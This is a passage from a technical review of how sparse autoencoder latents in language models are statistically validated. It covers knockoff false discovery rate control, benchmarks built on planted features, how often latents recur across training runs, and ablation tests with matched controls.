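There is evidence that Gaussian knockoffs can work on data that are far from Gaussian. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) applied them to HIV mutations, which are categorical, and the false discovery rate stayed near its target of 0.2 in almost all cases. But *When knockoffs fail* (Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2024) found that common ways of making knockoffs often violate exchangeability when candidates depend strongly on each other, which can push the error rate above its target. SAE latents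 overlap, so this is a concern even apart from the zeros.

The dependence may also be hard to detect. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (2026) constructs null scores that are pairwise uncorrelated but whose signs tend to agree in large groups. Whichever signs the groups share, some threshold meets the target while selecting almost only null candidates, so the false discovery rate is close to one.

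### Latents that the rule leaves out

Even perfect knockoffs would not show that the 383 unselected latents are noise, because the guarantee limits false finds among the selected latents but doesn't limit how many useful ones the rule misses. The rule seems to have missed some in this study. At most 180 latents had a negative W, so by the coin-flip argument at most about 360 should be null. That leaves roughly 150 or more that aren't null, and the list of 129 probably includes only about 118 of them.

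The equicorrelated construction makes misses more likely. Candès and colleagues warn that in large pools the smallest eigenvalue is usually tiny, so the knockoffs are nearly identical to the originals and the test has very little power. Enkhbayar also used the same s for latents with different variances. The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the smallest variance in the pool, so a latent with ten times that variance has a correlation with its knockoff of about 0.8 or more.

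Other latents may count as null only because the pool contains near-duplicates. If the SAE splits a concept into overlapping latents, each one may add little information beyond the others, even though all of them detect the concept.

The choice of pool also affects what a selection means. Enkhbayar's activity filter didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the comparison with knockoffs, but it removed 32,256 latents and left 512. A selected latent therefore adds information beyond the other 511 in the pool, but it might add nothing if the pool also included a rare latent that detects sentiment more directly.

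### What a sound version would need

The first requirement is a better model of how latents fire together. Language models are unusually well suited to this kind of modelling, because it requires no labels and researchers can collect activations on as much text as they like. Candès and colleagues list plentiful unlabelled data as one situation where their assumptions are reasonable.

Blain and colleagues propose making each decoy by predicting a candidate from the others, usually with a Lasso, and adding the prediction error from a random observation. This method brought the error rate back under control on simulated data and partly simulated brain scans. But it wouldn't reproduce the zeros of an SAE latent, because a prediction plus an unrelated error is rarely exactly zero. A model for latents would have to predict both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Researchers could instead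 record only whether each latent fired and adapt the methods geneticists use to make knockoffs of discrete data.

Researchers should test the knockoffs before using them. Blain and colleagues train a classifier to detect swaps between candidates and their knockoffs. If it does better than chance on new data, the knockoffs aren't exchangeable. With Gaussian copies of sparse latents, the classifier could succeed by looking for zeros.

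Knockoffs are also random, and Enkhbayar used a single seed, so repeating the analysis with new knockoffs would show how much the list of selected latents depends on which knockoffs were drawn. Scoring the selected latents on new sentences would show how well they predict. Duplicates require a different remedy, such as testing similar latents as a group.

For a handful of latents, the *conditional randomization test* of Candès and colleagues is a simpler alternative. The researcher replaces one latent with random values drawn from its distribution given all the other latents, refits the model, and repeats this many times. The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test, from the share of refits in which the replacement scores at least as well as the original. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that this test requires only the distribution of each candidate given the others, while knockoffs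 must be exchangeable all at once. The test has no minimum list size, so it can be used on a single French latent, but it needs many refits per latent, which makes it too slow for a large pool.

Later work on neural networks provides only some of these pieces. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, use knockoffs to select a network's input variables, not its neurons or latents. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) also selects inputs. Its method splits the data and controls the false discovery rate in large samples, but it gives no guarantee about how many relevant inputs it misses.

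Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, controlled for false finds among SAE latents without using knockoffs, in four language models and on tasks such as naming a country's language. They calculated a p-value for each latent with a method that accounts for dependence between latents, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the false discovery rate. (Its guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between p-values.) They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and kept another 1,755 for evaluation.

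They then tested whether the selected latents affect the model's answers. For each latent, they fitted a linear probe and used its coefficient to predict how much the answer's log-probability would change if they pushed the activations along the latent's direction. They used the model's gradients to calculate the actual effect of a small push. The median effect was only about 3 to 5% of the predicted effect. In one example, which they chose after seeing the results, the latent with the strongest association hardly changed the probability that the model would answer "Turkish", but the latent ranked 23rd did change it.

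Even a valid false discovery rate would concern only association with the label. A latent can add information about sentiment that no other latent in the pool provides, even if the model does not use it. Latents from an untrained network could also pass a knockoff test.

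## Planted features and interventions as tests

Nobody has even a partial list of a language model's true features to test against. Researchers can instead plant known features in artificial activations, check which latents reappear when they retrain a sparse autoencoder, or change a latent and measure the effect on the model's output.

### Recovering planted features

Alongside their frozen baselines, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation vector is

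x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features are active at a time. In one setting, all features are equally common. In the other, their frequencies range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, since real latents also vary widely in how often they fire.

They trained four types of SAE on these data and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, three of the types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance,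 and the same three recovered 7 to 9% of the features.

TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the equally common features and 43% of the unequal ones. A TopK SAE keeps exactly 20 latents for every input, while the other types let the number vary, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success also shows that the equally common features were recoverable, so the data doesn't explain why the other three types did worse on them.

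An SAE can explain this much variance without the true features because it has so many directions to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of nearly 0.4 with any given activation vector, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes roughly 15% of its squared length. Choosing 20 directions this way, one after another, would remove more than 90%. An SAE's encoder does less well because it picks all its latents at once, but explaining 67% of the variance is still unsurprising. A second reason applies when some features occur more often than others. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, and the most common 7 to 9% account for 50 to 59% of all feature activity.

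### Planted features that occur together

Korznikov and colleagues' planted features are active independently of each other, unlike real concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and made some of them correlated. They also arranged about two thirds in trees, so that a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents because a real model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

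They matched each latent to its closest feature and measured how well the latent's firing detected that feature. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the latents missed. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar gap in a real model.

An F1 of 0.88 is compatible with a recovery rate of 7 to 9% because the two numbers have different denominators. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over latents, so a feature that no latent represents doesn't lower the score. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over features. The first average matters more to a researcher who has already found a French latent, and the second to one who has searched for a French latent without finding it.

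Stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance and slightly lowered F1, probably because SAEs use one latent for features that often occur together. Crowding the features into fewer dimensions had a larger effect. The most informative results came from matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, as in the calculation above. With more crowding, they explained more of the variance but matched the planted features less well.

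The two groups rank the types of SAE differently. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, TopK again recovered the features best, and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK, but in their runs Matryoshka did better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The groups used different training settings and different scores, so their rankings may depend on these choices as much as on the type of SAE.

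Planted features can also test sparse probing itself. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and fitted sparse probes to detect individual planted features. Across the SAEs, the accuracy of one-latent probes had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the decoder directions matched the planted ones. The correlation was 0.01 for features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where it should be near zero.

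With 16 latents, however, the probes were more than 99% accurate on almost every SAE, although the average cosine between decoder directions and planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can therefore be almost perfectly accurate even when the SAE's latents are only roughly aligned with the true features.

### How closely planted data resemble activations

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. Correlations between features probably would, but their own data have unusually many active features per dimension. If all features are equally strong and m others are active in d dimensions, the others' random overlap with a given feature has a standard deviation of about √(m/d) times that feature's signal. This ratio is 0.44 for their data, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, and 0.21 for SynthSAEBench, where 34 are active on average.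 It would be 0.26 for a layer of Gemma-2-2B if about 160 features were active, a typical number for the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the length of their activation vectors to a layer of Pythia-160M. They set the crowding to the level that a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But nobody knows how many features Gemma has, or how strongly they correlate. Each feature in the artificial data is also a single direction, which may not be true of some concepts in real models.

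The benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models, such as the good probing scores of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstruction, which is some evidence that it captures relevant properties. But a failure on planted data is more informative than a success, because the data satisfy the assumptions that SAEs make. TopK's success on planted data may have been misleading. On real activations, frozen TopK SAEs stayed competitive with trained ones, as did the other types, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. They may be right, although the comparison used benchmark scores, which don't measure how many true features TopK recovered.

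### Latents that recur across training runs

SAE training starts from random values, so two runs on the same activations can end with different latents. If a latent reflects something definite in the activations, one might expect it to appear in both runs. Chanin cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of latents appear in both.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with the same text in the same order. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Chance can't explain these matches, because the best of 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 would reach a cosine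 of only about 0.16.

The average latent recurred in 75% of runs, compared with the 30% in the earlier study, which also compared encoder directions. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. With an older type that uses an L1 penalty, 81% of latents were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but these SAEs explained less of the variance.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents weren't arbitrary, since the main directions spanned by those in one run also accounted well for those in another. This can happen when several features lie in one plane. Any two non-parallel axes in the plane can describe it, so different runs may settle on different axes. In an artificial example with 100 features, the researchers put 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

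For a sparse probe, a French latent that vanishes on retraining may still have pointed to something real, such as a group of directions that together separate French from related languages. But agreement between subspaces is weaker evidence than agreement between latents. In GPT-2, the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, too many to identify any particular concept.

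An SAE can score well on probing even when few of its latents recur in another SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million tokens or more with a reference trained on 500 million. One-latent probes did about as well on the SAEs trained on less data. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched a latent in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The probes may have used some of the few latents that did match, since common latents tend to be more stable. If they didn't, quite different latents must have detected the same concepts about equally well, which would weaken any claim that one of them is privileged.

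Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs will converge on the same latents as data increase, under conditions that include training finding the best possible SAE and there being only one best SAE, apart from the order of its latents. When there is no unique solution, as in the example of the plane, more data can't make up for it.

### Why recurrence doesn't prove use

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable latents was far lower than for the trained network. Recurrence can therefore be evidence of learned information. It distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, which automatic descriptions of latents would not reliably have done.

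A latent's recurrence across SAE runs is much weaker evidence that the model uses it. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, regardless of what later layers do with them, so information left over from an earlier step will produce a recurring latent if it is common and strong enough. Different runs can also repeat the same mistake. For example, if SAEs tend to merge two correlated concepts, the merged latent may appear in every run.

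Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents matter more as a group than unstable ones. They replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions and masked some of the latents. Masking stable latents harmed next-word prediction more than masking four times as many unstable ones, although stable latents fire only about 2.4 times as often. This doesn't establish what any single stable latent does, or whether the model uses it for the concept in its label.

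*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* gives a direct example of concepts that recur without having a distinctive effect. It studies a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings inferred from option prices. The researchers knew in advance which quantities should matter. Five families of concepts recurred across SAE training runs: the option's strike price relative to the market price, the market price itself, interest rates, and the skew and curvature of the earlier volatility curve. Probes could recover three of these (market price, skew and curvature) on held-out data, along with the earlier overall level of volatility.

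The researchers then used *patching*, which replaces a latent's value on one input with its value from another. They compared the effect on the forecast with the effect of patching randomly chosen latents. The strike-price family's effect was 4.49 times as large as this baseline, while the other four families had average effects at or below it.

The network may still use the other four. Random latents can also carry useful information, so an effect no larger than theirs shows only that the selected latents don't stand out from random ones. Skew also had an effect in combination with strike price. Patching latents for both together produced a stronger interaction than patching most of 300 random pairs (p = 0.030).

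### Null acceptance and consequence agreement

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) separates two ways a test can mislead. The *null acceptance rate* is the share of deliberately empty candidates (nulls) that pass the test. The *consequence agreement rate* is the share of accepted non-null candidates that also pass an independent test of what the claim implies. A third measure, the *positive acceptance rate*, is the share of known genuine candidates that pass. It guards against a test that rejects everything.

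In physics, researchers often judge a simplified model of a system by whether it can predict its own future states. A model that maps every state to zero passes this test perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, a null acceptance rate of 96%, and failed on the other five only because of numerical errors.

The same study tested SAE latents in two small Pythia language models, at two layers each. For each latent, the researchers found the next token that was most over-represented when the latent fired, and called this token its concept. A latent passed the enrichment test if its concept was more than four times as common as usual when the latent fired. They also tested four nulls at each layer: a random direction, a latent's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the original direction with noise added, and a latent that almost never fired.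 All 16 nulls failed.

These nulls were easy to reject. None scored above 1.2, while the selected latents typically scored about 55. More importantly, the researchers chose the 150 most enriched latents from thousands at each layer but did not select the nulls from a similarly large pool, so the best of several thousand random directions might still have passed.

### Ablation with matched controls

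To test the consequences, the researchers ablated each selected latent, subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. They did this on different articles from the ones they had used to choose the concepts. Their score was

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference

where ΔL_C is the average rise in loss where the next token is the latent's concept, and ΔL_other is the average rise elsewhere. Ablation supported a latent if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive.

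Removing any active latent may disturb the model, so the researchers compared each selected latent with three controls from the same layer. The controls fired about as often and as strongly but had other concepts, and the researchers scored them on the selected latent's concept. Ablation supported 45% of the 405 latents they could test this way, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The 95% interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points.

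The test was stricter for the controls, because at least two of the three had to pass. With a single control per latent, the controls' pass rate was 0.02, still far below that of the enriched latents. Enrichment therefore helps identify which latents affect a concept, but more than half of the enriched latents failed the ablation test.

The researchers revised several parts of the analysis after seeing their first results, 0.46 for the selected latents and 0.07 for controls, but the main result hardly changed. The choice of denominator matters more. Of the 600 selected latents, 191 had concepts that were too rare in the new articles to test, and counting those as failures lowers the supported share from 0.45 to 0.31. Of the 191, 118 had the same concept, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred in a single article. Those latents may have been responding to something else about that article.

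### What a failed ablation can mean

If ablating a latent has little effect, the model may not use it for the concept, or other latents may make it redundant. Suppose that two latents each multiply the odds of the correct next word by 150, and that without either the model gives the word a probability of 50%. Removing one latent lowers the probability from almost 100% to 99.3% and raises the loss by 0.007. Removing both raises the loss by 0.69. Removing latents one at a time could therefore make both look unimportant. Ablating similar latents together would reveal the redundancy, but the Pythia study didn't do this.

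The test may also miss real effects. Some concepts occurred only about 30 times in the test articles, so their scores were noisy. A latent whose true effect is twice the standard error will pass only about half the time.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers ablated directions that should matter. For each concept, they used the model's gradient to find the direction that most increases the score of the concept's token.

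| Model and layer | Enriched latents supported | Matched controls supported | Gradient directions supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

In the smaller model, the test detected about 90% of the gradient directions but supported only 40% of the enriched latents. Insensitivity to strong effects therefore can't explain most of the latents' failures, though the test may have missed weak effects. At layer 8 of the larger model, the test detected only 7% of the gradient directions. These directions seem to have been poor controls, because removing one usually harmed other predictions more than predictions of the concept. The test could evidently detect effects at that layer, since it supported 42% of the latents.

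The researchers also tried the opposite intervention, adding a latent's direction where the latent was silent. 65% of the latents passed this test, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. About 30% passed neither. Redundancy could explain why some latents passed only the second test, because adding a signal can help even when removing it does no harm. But pushing the activations along a direction can also change the output in ways that never occur in normal use, and this experiment had no matched controls.

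Planted features also let researchers check an intervention test on an SAE they know to be perfect. Chanin did this with spurious correlation removal, a standard benchmark. It trains a probe on data where two concepts always occur together, then deletes the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. At the usual setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the benchmark deleted 500 latents instead of 10, SAEs that matched the planted features better tended to score worse.
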